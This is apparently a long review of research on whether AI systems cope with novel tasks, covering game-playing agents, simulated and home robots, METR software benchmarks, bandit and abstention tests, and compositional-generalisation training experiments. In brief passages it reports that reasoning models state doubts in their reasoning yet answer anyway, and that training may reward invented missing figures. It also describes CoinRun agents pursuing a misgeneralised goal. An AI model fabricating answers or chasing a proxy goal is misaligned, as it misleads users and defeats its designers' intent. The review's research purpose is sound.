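The agent detected fewer than a third of the hard changes to positions and colours, yet it won more games than before. It chose each move by calculating the value of the resulting position from current rents, dice odds and similar quantities, many of which it read directly from the game. Its decisions could therefore adjust to a new layout even if it never reported one. The win rate may also have risen because the change hurt its opponents more than the agent.

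When the change introduced a new class of object or action, the agent detected it more often but won little more than 25% of its games, the average for a four-player game. Its formula could not account for anything the developers had not anticipated. One competitor won 43.2% of games in this category, although no competitor detected more than 24% of the changes.

The agent was not a language model, so its scores provide little evidence about current systems, but the method would work well for testing them. A single score for winning would not have shown whether the agent failed to notice a change or noticed it but didn't know what to do.

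### Simulated robots

This kind of diagnosis is harder with robots, because a robot may interpret a new situation correctly and still drop the object. In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The model writes code to direct the robot, while a separate controller keeps it balanced.

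Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could save instructions for itself. Artificial Analysis then scored the models in scenes with different layouts, lighting and other details. An unfinished task could earn partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Claude Fable 5.1 came last with 29.1.

| Task | Result in the changed scenes |
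|---|---|
| Crossing a warehouse without moving packages | Full marks for all nine models |
| Putting a box on a shelf | Every success involved pressing the box between the palms |
| Loading a dishwasher | Five dishes in the rack in 90 trials |
| Loading a washing machine | No laundry in the machine |

All nine models navigated unfamiliar scenes successfully, and the failures were concentrated in tasks that required the robot to grasp something. This points to motor control as the main obstacle rather than unfamiliar scenes, which should have hurt navigation too because a new layout directly affects which way to walk.

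The laundry result in particular doesn't measure transfer, because a model has to acquire a skill before it can fail to transfer it. A stricter comparison would also report scores from the practice scenes, which would show whether a model has trouble with the task itself or only with doing it in a changed room. The test also involves less novelty than ARC-AGI-3, because after five practice runs the model knows the goal and has already tried the controls.

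GPT-6 Astra, which had reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 two months earlier with a harness that added memory, scored 46.1 on the humanoid test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 25 points higher. ARC-AGI-3 could hardly have shown this difference with that harness, because both models were at the top of its scale. The newer model may have become better at learning from practice, at spatial reasoning or simply at writing code for robots.

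A second simulated test supports the distinction between understanding and control. *RoboDojo* (2026) includes eight tasks that give the robot an unfamiliar instruction but require only skills found in the training data. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined GPT-6 Astra's results on the benchmark's 42 tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that required precise movement. The best specialised robot models were more precise but could not cope with changes in what an instruction meant. Astra briefly had the highest average, but according to the article, a couple more precision tasks could have put another model first.

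Still, general training can be enough for many simple manipulation tasks. Unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts in an Nvidia simulation without fine-tuning on robot data. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia did not run it in the same evaluation. Two specialised models that Nvidia did run scored 36.8% and 28.0%. This is impressive transfer from other training, but each success cost about $36 in computation. A cheaper method succeeded in 66.3% of attempts and averaged 18.6 seconds per inference, while the specialised models took milliseconds.

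The layer of software between a language model and its robot also affects the results. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a study in which none of twelve leading models matched the reliability of human-written robot programs in a single attempt. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls. With new tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The model was the same, so a poor understanding of the task cannot fully explain the original failures.

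### Physical robots in unseen homes

Chollet's example of broad generalisation was a robot that makes coffee in a random kitchen. The robotics company Figure came fairly close to this in September 2026, when it tested its humanoid in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that had not been used in its training. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes the three tasks: tidying a living room, folding towels and putting them away, and making a bed. Figure used a fixed version of its Helix 2.5 system for each task and did not adjust it between homes.

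The robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not first trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure kept the task-specific training data and other conditions the same for both versions. If these numbers are right, the data on human behaviour caused most of the success. The result resembles the findings on CLIP's varied training images and counts against the view that performance in new places requires a fundamentally different mechanism.

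But these are the company's own figures, which no outside researchers have reviewed. They also don't show how much difficulty the unfamiliar homes added. If the same robot completed 60% of tasks in homes where it had trained, its failures would mostly come from the tasks themselves, but if it completed 95%, the new surroundings would be the main problem. The robot had also practised all three tasks elsewhere, so the test did not require it to work out an unknown goal.

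Relying on more data to make robots reliable may require very large amounts of it. A roboticist interviewed in Béchard's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* said that an impressive system might still fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. In his experience, each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data.

### Messy software tasks

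Most evidence about AI systems at work comes from software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and used those times to estimate the length of task each model could complete half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it also examined whether models did worse on "messy" tasks. It scored each task that took people at least a minute, giving one point for each of 16 features that make real work harder than a tidy exercise.

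Several of these features closely resemble the difficulties of an unfamiliar game. A mistake may be irreversible, each attempt may use up limited resources, and the agent may not be able to tell whether its own action caused what happened or whether it has succeeded. Models did worse on messier tasks, and no model completed more than 30% of the messiest half. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are closest to real work.

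The 30% limit applies only to models released by early 2025. The best of them succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, compared with around 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later. METR also found that models were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This favours the view that messiness is an ordinary difficulty that more capable models gradually overcome. If adaptation were a separate missing ability, progress should have been slower on the messier tasks.

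The test had few very messy tasks, though. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, while METR thought that writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15. A trend among fairly tidy tasks may not hold for work that messy. METR also noted that its tasks differed from real work in having automatic scoring, no other agents to compete or cooperate with, and surroundings that typically changed only when the model acted.

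Witkin points out that people also work much more slowly in unfamiliar settings. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside programmers it had hired. A model with no experience of a company's code may therefore compare poorly with an employee partly because the employee has had months to learn it.

The kind of task matters even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models could handle tasks of about the same length in mathematics as in software, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when using a computer by sight. Poor perception was one reason, so a model may fail at ordinary office work even if it has no particular trouble adapting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that its roughly 230 tasks differ in topic and messiness, and that the mix of tasks at each length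 strongly affects the results.

A more direct approach is to test whether a task's distance from the training data predicts failure. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tried this with four models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. For each task, it compared the models' success rate with the rate predicted from the task's length, then looked for factors that explained the difference, including closeness to the training distribution. The first results were unpromising. Novelty may matter less than expected, or an outsider's rating of how close a task is to secret training data may be too inaccurate to reveal an effect.

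### A ten-month factory pilot

In 2025 Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for ten months. Market Business News reports that it moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 operating hours. That is about one part every 50 seconds. BMW says the robot helped to produce more than 30,000 cars.

The robot's work at BMW is good evidence that it can keep doing one job for a long time, but very weak evidence that it can adapt. BMW prepared the factory for the robot by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving the 5G coverage. The output figures also do not show how often the robot met something new or needed a person to step in.

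Other commercial uses have a similar bias, because companies choose jobs they expect robots to manage. Epoch AI found that the robot tasks in commercial use, such as warehouse picking and delivery, were simpler and already handled well by purpose-built systems. Low use is just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why people still write so many of their own emails if models can do hour-long tasks, and acknowledges that this may be partly because people underuse the systems they have.

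Failures in the field can also have causes unrelated to adaptation. Understanding Robots describes three failures. Fauna Robotics' robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on one very high-friction carpet. Fetch Robotics' warehouse software did badly because its simulation was based on the false assumption that workers would always go to the nearest robot. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position. The causes were a new condition, a false assumption and a hardware fault, but someone who knew only that each robot had failed in a new place could not tell them apart.

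Fauna responded by buying more carpets. This is sensible engineering, but the same carpet can no longer test how the robot copes with something new. Human help also makes adaptation harder to measure. 1X plans to let owners of its NEO home robot schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks, so a successful chore could be partly the expert's work. To measure adaptation in such homes, 1X would have to record what was new to the robot, when an expert took over, and how often the robot failed at the same chore in familiar conditions.

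## Exploring, updating and deciding under uncertainty

Failures in homes and factories are hard to diagnose because many things can go wrong at once. Decision experiments are simpler because the model reads a short text and picks from a few options, and researchers can often calculate the best choice. Many of these experiments also involve chance, unlike ARC-AGI-3's games.

Acting well under uncertainty takes four steps, and experiments can test them separately. The player has to notice that something is unknown, choose an action that will reveal it, use the result to update a belief, and act on the new belief.

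### Two levers

Suppose lever A pays 1 with probability 0.6. Lever B is equally likely to be good, paying 1 with probability 0.9, or bad, paying 1 with probability 0.2. The player can learn B's type by pulling it, but can never learn whether A's next pull will pay, however often they pull it.

With only one pull, A is better, because B pays 0.55 on average. With ten pulls, it is worth trying B first. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that B is good after each result:

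If B pays: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 82%

If B doesn't pay: (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 11%

If B pays on the first pull, its expected payment rises to about 0.77 and the player should stay with it; otherwise it falls to about 0.28 and the player should switch to A. B pays on the first pull 55% of the time, so each of the other nine pulls is worth an average of 0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.6, or about 0.695. The expected total is 0.55 + 9 × 0.695 ≈ 6.8, compared with 6.0 for a player who never leaves A.

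The trial loses 0.05 on the first pull and gains about 0.095 on each later one, so it is worthwhile even with only two pulls. This gain is the value of the information. It is limited, because even a player who knew B's type from the start would average only 7.5 over ten pulls. A player who keeps updating can get closer to that limit by going back to A if B fails on its second pull, which raises the average to about 6.95.

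A player can go wrong at any of the four steps. One player treats B as a lever with a known 55% chance of paying out. Another knows that B might be good but never tries it. A third sees B fail but still thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad. A fourth works out that B is better but still pulls A.

### Noticing what is missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions have no definite answer. In one, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Others have a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. A model succeeds on these questions if it expresses doubt, points out the gap or asks for the missing fact. Another language model marked the responses and agreed with human markers on 88% of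 a sample.

Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. Abstention fell even on mathematics problems, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further but did not improve its abstention.

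However, the models' written reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, but the models fail to decline the unsolvable ones. An instruction describing when not to answer also made the models in AbstentionBench abstain more often.

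Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such an instruction fixes the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But the results fit a trained habit at least as well as an inability. If every training problem has an answer, a model can sometimes earn a reward by inventing a missing number, but never by stopping to ask for it. The Tülu 3 models, which their developers published at each stage of training, support this explanation. They got worse at abstaining in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

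Knowing what to ask is more useful than just knowing that something is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact, along with a list of possible questions. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many are left, the right question is how many she had at first. The benchmark also includes logic problems, which use rules about an imaginary person, and planning problems, which involve stacking blocks whose starting arrangement is only partly known.

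| Model | School mathematics | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 30.1% | 7.5% |

Li and colleagues tested whether asking for a missing fact is harder than solving the problem once the fact is supplied. They restored the fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. On these problems, Gemini's score for choosing the right question stayed at 37.4% in logic and rose to 53.8% in planning. They concluded that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to identify what is missing from it.

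The planning result supports this better than the logic result does, because models could often pass the logic test's check for solvable problems by guessing. The completed logic problems have true-or-false answers, and a problem counted as solvable if the model got any one of its completed versions right. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, did this for 1,101 of the 1,150 logic problems but picked the right question in about 0.1% of them.

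Much of the difficulty may come from the amount of searching required. The logic problems have 38 variables on average, compared with 3.5 in the mathematics problems. A simple search program that looked three steps back from the goal scored 39% in logic, close to the models' scores. When it looked ten steps back, it scored 99.8%.

In a separate test, the models could reply "not sure" to planning problems, 41.8% of which were incomplete. GPT-4o gave that reply 0.7% of the time, Gemini 1.4% and Claude 4.6%. The models evidently tended strongly to answer anyway.

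### Choosing what to try

The standard test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown odds of a reward. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and two weaker models on a version with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time.

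They compared the models with two simple algorithms. The "greedy" one presses each button once, then always picks the one with the best average so far. If the best button fails on its first press, the algorithm may never try it again. UCB (upper confidence bound) avoids this by adding a bonus to each button's average, which is larger for buttons it has rarely pressed.

In over 60% of runs of 500 presses, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and then stopped choosing it. More presses don't help in such a run, because the model gets no further evidence about a button it never presses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tried different prompts in runs of 100 presses.

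| Player | Runs without the best button in the second half |
|---|---|
| UCB | 2% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, with a summary of each button's results | 60% |
| GPT-4, with a hint to explore | 70% |
| GPT-4, with step-by-step reasoning | 50% |
| GPT-4, with all three and a reminder to reason | 0% |

Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs, so the differences between 50%, 60% and 70% mean little. But a summary alone did not solve the problem, which suggests that lost history is not the whole explanation. In a larger test with the hint and the reasoning, replacing the summary with a full list of past presses raised the failure rate from 3% to 12%. That difference is about four runs in 40, too few to show reliably that the summary mattered.

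These results describe a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. An early reasoning model did much better at a different kind of exploration. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them into new items. Only about 1.3% of possible pairs work. In 500 attempts, OpenAI's o1 found 177 items, GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama models found 25 and 9.

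The 29,493 human players found 42 on average, but they made only about 159 attempts each. GPT-4o therefore did worse compared with people than the totals suggest, and o1's lead is partly due to its extra attempts. Players of *Little Alchemy 2*, a popular game, also share its recipes online, so o1 may have memorized some of them.

Pan and colleagues examined what guided each choice. A player can favour items they have seldom used, or items likely to lead to many others ("human" leads to 83 new items, "alien" to one). This potential influenced people's choices, and o1's even more, but had little effect on the other models' choices. Making those models' choices more random led them to try seldom-used items more often, but did not make them any better at identifying promising ones.

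Pan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the larger Llama model. Signals that predicted its choices were strongest in its first processing layer, while the clearest signal for an item's potential appeared in layer 72. They concluded that the model decides too early, before it takes an item's potential into account. But when they switched off the signal in layer 72, the model relied on potential even less. Late layers must therefore still affect the choice, which makes it doubtful that the model has decided by then.

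### Updating beliefs

In both of these games, a model must look for its own evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) removed that step. A model recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer, who then reveals which they prefer. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer what the customer cares about. Because there are only 624 possible customers, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly, as in the lever example.

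The researchers measured accuracy on new sets of flights after one round and after five. Guessing would score 33%.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round, but people also fell far short of the Bayesian program. Llama 3 70B improved more than people did and had a higher final score. Falling short of the Bayesian program is therefore not evidence that a system lacks an ability that people have. The human figures cover only 48 of the 624 customers.

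Qiu and colleagues tried asking the models for step-by-step reasoning, describing the flights purely in numbers, and allowing 30 rounds instead of five. None of these changes led to a meaningful improvement, so the wording and a lack of evidence were probably not the cause of the models' trouble.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them on the customer's actual choices. Gemma, for example, reached a final accuracy of 76% when trained to imitate the program, compared with 61% when trained on the actual choices.

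The lever example suggests why a teacher that makes mistakes can be more useful. A teacher that already knew B's type would pull B from the start if it was good and A if it was bad. A pupil that doesn't know B's type can't learn to do that. A Bayesian teacher tries B, sometimes loses, and shows the pupil how to respond to the result.

The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and to choosing real products from a simulated online shop. The table gives accuracy before and after training on flights alone, measured after five rounds for flights and hotels and after the final round for shopping.

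| Model | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 76% | 37% → 66% | 54% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% → 75% | 41% → 65% | 59% → 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 68% | 36% → 59% | 43% → 69% |

The hotel task has almost the same structure as the flight task, so the shopping result is better evidence of transfer than the hotel result. But in all three tasks the customer reveals the right answer whatever the model recommends. The models learned to use evidence they were given, but the experiment does not show whether they would look for evidence themselves.

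The Bayesian program's performance also depends on its assumptions that customers choose consistently and that all preferences are equally likely. When 500 real people chose flights, their choices did not always match the preferences they had just stated, and the trained models did better than the program. The untrained models also did fairly well after one round, probably because most people like cheap flights, but the models' performance did not improve with more rounds.

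*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) returns to the flight task and measures the probability that a model gives each flight, not just which one it picks. These probabilities can distinguish a model that is almost certain from one that is close to guessing. But the paper uses models from the original study, so it cannot show how newer reasoning models update their beliefs.

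### Acting on the answer

A model can work out the right choice and then make a different one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's value, and press the button with the highest value. It identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but with either figure the model chose the best button it had already tried about three times as often as the right one.

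In each of these cases, the model's own calculation gave an untried button the highest value, but the model pressed one it had already tried. This follows because the two choices would have been the same if the highest-value button had been one the model had already tried.

The flight study found a similar gap. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the customer's preferences, for example how much the customer cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5. An ordinary program then used the ratings to choose a flight. The program's choices were generally more accurate than the models' direct recommendations, so the models had picked up information about the customer that they did not fully use.

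The real travellers in the same study were not perfectly consistent either. But a traveller who says price matters and then pays more for a shorter flight may be making a reasonable compromise. That explanation doesn't fit Gemma, which had been instructed to follow a rule and had applied it correctly.

### Calculation, lost history or not seeking information

In the most informative test of the cause, Schmied and colleagues' software made the models press every button once before choosing for themselves. Gemma 2 27B then did almost as well as UCB. It could use the evidence once it had it, so its main problem in the bandit games was that it explored too little. Without the forced presses, it tried only about 6.5 of 10 buttons in 50 presses and mostly stopped trying new ones after the first ten presses.

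Gemma 2 2B tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. After many repetitions, it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model. The larger model chose based on rewards, but still settled too soon on the best button it had seen.

But not exploring can be the right decision. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, two of the Gemma models did better than UCB. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short game, because UCB would catch up with more presses. But a player with only 50 presses gains nothing from information that would only be useful after the game ends, just as a player with a single pull should choose lever A.

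The failure to explore also seems to be partly a habit that training can change. When Schmied and colleagues gave a model an extra reward during training for pressing an untried button, the share of buttons it tried rose from 50% to 70%.

Poor exploration cannot explain the flight results, because the models received the evidence without having to look for it. Their main weakness in that task was turning several observations into a belief. This is closer to a calculation problem, though an unusual one, since training on examples helped far more than instructions to reason did. Calculation probably mattered in QuestBench too, because the right question was often many steps away from the goal.

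The evidence for lost history is weaker in these experiments than in ARC-AGI-3, but lost history may matter more in long games. In *Playing With AI* (2026), a test of chatbots on the 1977 text adventure *Zork*, ChatGPT repeatedly went back to a mailbox it had already emptied. The paper suggests that the model may have effectively lost access to facts from much earlier in a long conversation. It did not test this, which could be done by giving the model a list of places it had already searched.

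In early 2026, a widely used chatbot still explored badly in *Zork*. Claude Opus 4.6, also from early 2026, was still weak at noticing changed rules, scoring under 20% on this task in AutumnBench. By September, GPT-6 Astra was learning ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than most people, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to explore. But in those games, pressing a button once can be enough to learn what it does. Gemma's reluctance to try unfamiliar buttons and the smaller models' failure to update both appeared in tasks where one observation was not enough. The studies that found these problems used models from 2025 or earlier.

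The lever game could test current models. A model that understands the value of information should choose A when it has one pull and start with B when it has ten, whereas a model that has merely learned to try everything would start with B both times. Researchers could change the odds in each game so that the model could not rely on a remembered answer. After each pull, they could also ask the model for the probability that B is good, to see whether a wrong choice came from a wrong belief or from a failure to act on a correct one.

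## Training experiments on which skills carry over to new tasks

Training experiments are the strongest evidence about why skills do or don't carry over to new tasks, although most use small systems and artificial tasks. Researchers choose what a system learns from, change one thing and train again. If the results differ, the change is the likely cause. When a finished commercial system fails at a new game, an outsider usually cannot tell what training it lacked.

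Suppose an agent that has learned ten games starts on an eleventh. Its zero-shot score is what it gets before any practice on the new game, say 20%. Its speed of learning is how much practice it needs to reach some standard, such as ten rounds to reach 80%. Both figures would also look good if the new game were easy, so researchers can compare the agent with an identical one that starts from scratch. If the untrained agent scores 30% after ten rounds, the earlier training added 50 percentage points at that stage. The difference can also be negative, when habits from the old games hurt performance on the new one. Figure made a similar comparison when it tested its household robot with and without earlier training on human behaviour.

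### New combinations of known words

A person who learns the verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice." Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a mind that works with symbols would have this ability automatically, but that nothing about a neural network guarantees it.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument with an experiment called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into actions (JUMP JUMP). Lake and Baroni trained many versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and held back different commands for the test.

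| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks had practised one command, "turn left" or "jump", only on its own, and had seen every other verb in combinations. "Turn left" was easier because its action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", which showed the networks how it fits into a longer sequence. The only training command that produced the action JUMP was "jump" by itself. A learner that had grasped "twice" as a general rule could have applied it to "jump" without seeing examples, but the networks needed them. When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached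 88.4%.

Even the successes were odd. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

Researchers then tried to improve the results by changing the network's design. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported much better results on SCAN from a network that handles word order and word meaning separately. However, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation.

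More data of the same kind only partly helps. *-CFQ* (2020) found that new combinations remained difficult at every training size, although more data kept helping. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested the amount and variety of data separately in an image task. Accuracy fell by 27–95% on combinations of features that the networks had not seen together, and more images of the familiar combinations did not fix this. Networks succeeded only when the training images covered a wide enough range of concepts.

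### Practice at learning new languages

Lake and Baroni suggested in their SCAN paper that a network might discover general rules if it practised in many settings with related rules. They tested this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using 100,000 small artificial languages. In one language, "dax" means a red disc, "lug" means a blue disc, "dax fep" means three red discs, and "dax kiki lug" means a blue disc followed by a red one. The network receives up to 14 translated examples and must translate new phrases. The words mean something else in the next language, so the network can only do well across the languages by working out each one from its examples. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

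After training, the network's weights stayed fixed. The best version's most likely translation was correct for every test phrase in a new language. Twenty-five people got 80.7% right on the same test.

Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN, by repeatedly changing which word stood for which action. The error rate on new combinations with "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. Both networks used the same standard transformer design, the type behind modern language models, so the improvement must have come from the training. But the method did not help with commands that needed longer action sequences, where the error rate was still 100%.

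In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) replied that the network had trained on the same task and class of languages that the test used. They ran the published network on 100 new phrases in the original test language, trying every assignment of words to colours. It translated 51 phrases correctly under all the assignments, 24 under some and 25 under none. For one phrase, accuracy was 62% when the colour held back from the combined examples was green and 16% when it was yellow, although colour should make no difference to a system that has learned the rule.

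The most revealing test replaced the word for "three times" with words for other numbers. The network could learn words for repeating a disc two to eight times, the range it had practised, though its accuracy fell as the number rose. It could not learn a word for nine times, or even for once. The network's known trouble with long outputs might explain the failure at nine, but not the failure at one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those rules, although it had practised shorter and longer ones.

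The researchers did not test people on the new phrases, so the size of any gap between people and the network is unknown. They suspect that people would do better, which seems likely for a word that means "once".

Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged that their method works when a new language resembles those in training, and that meta-learning alone will not let a standard network generalize beyond that range. They also suggested that children may become systematic through practice. If so, the network's skill cannot be dismissed because it came from training. The more serious problem is that the skill was narrow. A child who understands "twice" and "three times" does not need training on thousands of new languages to understand "once".

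Goodale and Mascarenhas attribute some of this narrowness to the network's frozen weights, which prevent it from learning symbols outside its original vocabulary. An older method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), instead prepares a network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task with a little further training. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite a network that was trained this way on artificial languages and then learned from English text, whose words were all new to it. Test-time training on ARC puzzles similarly changes the weights when the network is given a new problem.

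### Chains of reasoning steps

Writing out intermediate steps might help a reasoning model break an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string before its answer.

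The models were perfect on pairs of operations from their training data but not on new pairs.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except move–move | Move, then move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except replace–replace | Replace, then replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| One order of replace and move | The opposite order | 0% | 100% |

Training explains these errors. In the first row, the model had practised moving a letter, but had always replaced the letters next. It carried out the first step correctly and then replaced the letters, as it had in training. In the last row, it apparently carried out the operations in the order it knew. The answer was right only because the order doesn't matter for this pair, since APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

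Even the 0.01% was luck, because the wrong operation sometimes produces the right answer. For a string like ANAN, moving the first letter to the end and replacing every letter both give NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, about 0.006%, have this property.

Length mattered just as much. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter strings right, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues also changed the question format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols, and accuracy fell as they changed more. This evidence is weaker because deleting a letter can remove information the model needs.

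The results were similar for models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and for two larger existing models that Zhao and colleagues trained further on the same tasks. They concluded that written reasoning reproduces patterns from training instead of following logic. They support this with a theorem that limits the error on test data:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × discrepancy + sampling allowance

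Here B is the largest possible error, and the discrepancy measures how far the test distribution differs from the training distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test contains only pairs of operations absent from training, the discrepancy is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is too high to rule out any possible error. Failure on new pairs is therefore consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it.

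The experiments show that writing out steps is not enough to make a model apply them in new combinations. But they did little to teach the models that operations are interchangeable, because the main tests used only two operations and an additional test introduced a third. By contrast, Lake and Baroni trained their network on thousands of different rules.

The conclusion also depends on how transfer is measured. In zero-shot tests, the models scored almost zero on new pairs, but they learned them quickly once about 0.015% of the further training data came from the new kind of problem. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It is also what one would expect if the models had learned the individual operations and needed only a few examples to combine them.

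### New levels and misplaced goals

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how much variety a game-playing agent needs in training to do well on new levels. Their Procgen suite has 16 simple video games, and a program can generate unlimited levels for each. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, always for 200 million time steps, and tested them on levels they had not seen.

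Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones. In some games, the gap closed only when agents trained on as many as 10,000 levels. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels.

Apparent skill was most misleading in agents that always played the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the early levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, the agents proved to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. Researchers trained agents in much the same way in older work on Atari games.

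Procgen's standard games need little memory or exploration, so a high score shows that an agent can play new levels of a known game, but not that it can work out an unfamiliar one. A low score also doesn't show what went wrong. In one of the games, CoinRun, the agent runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin there, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

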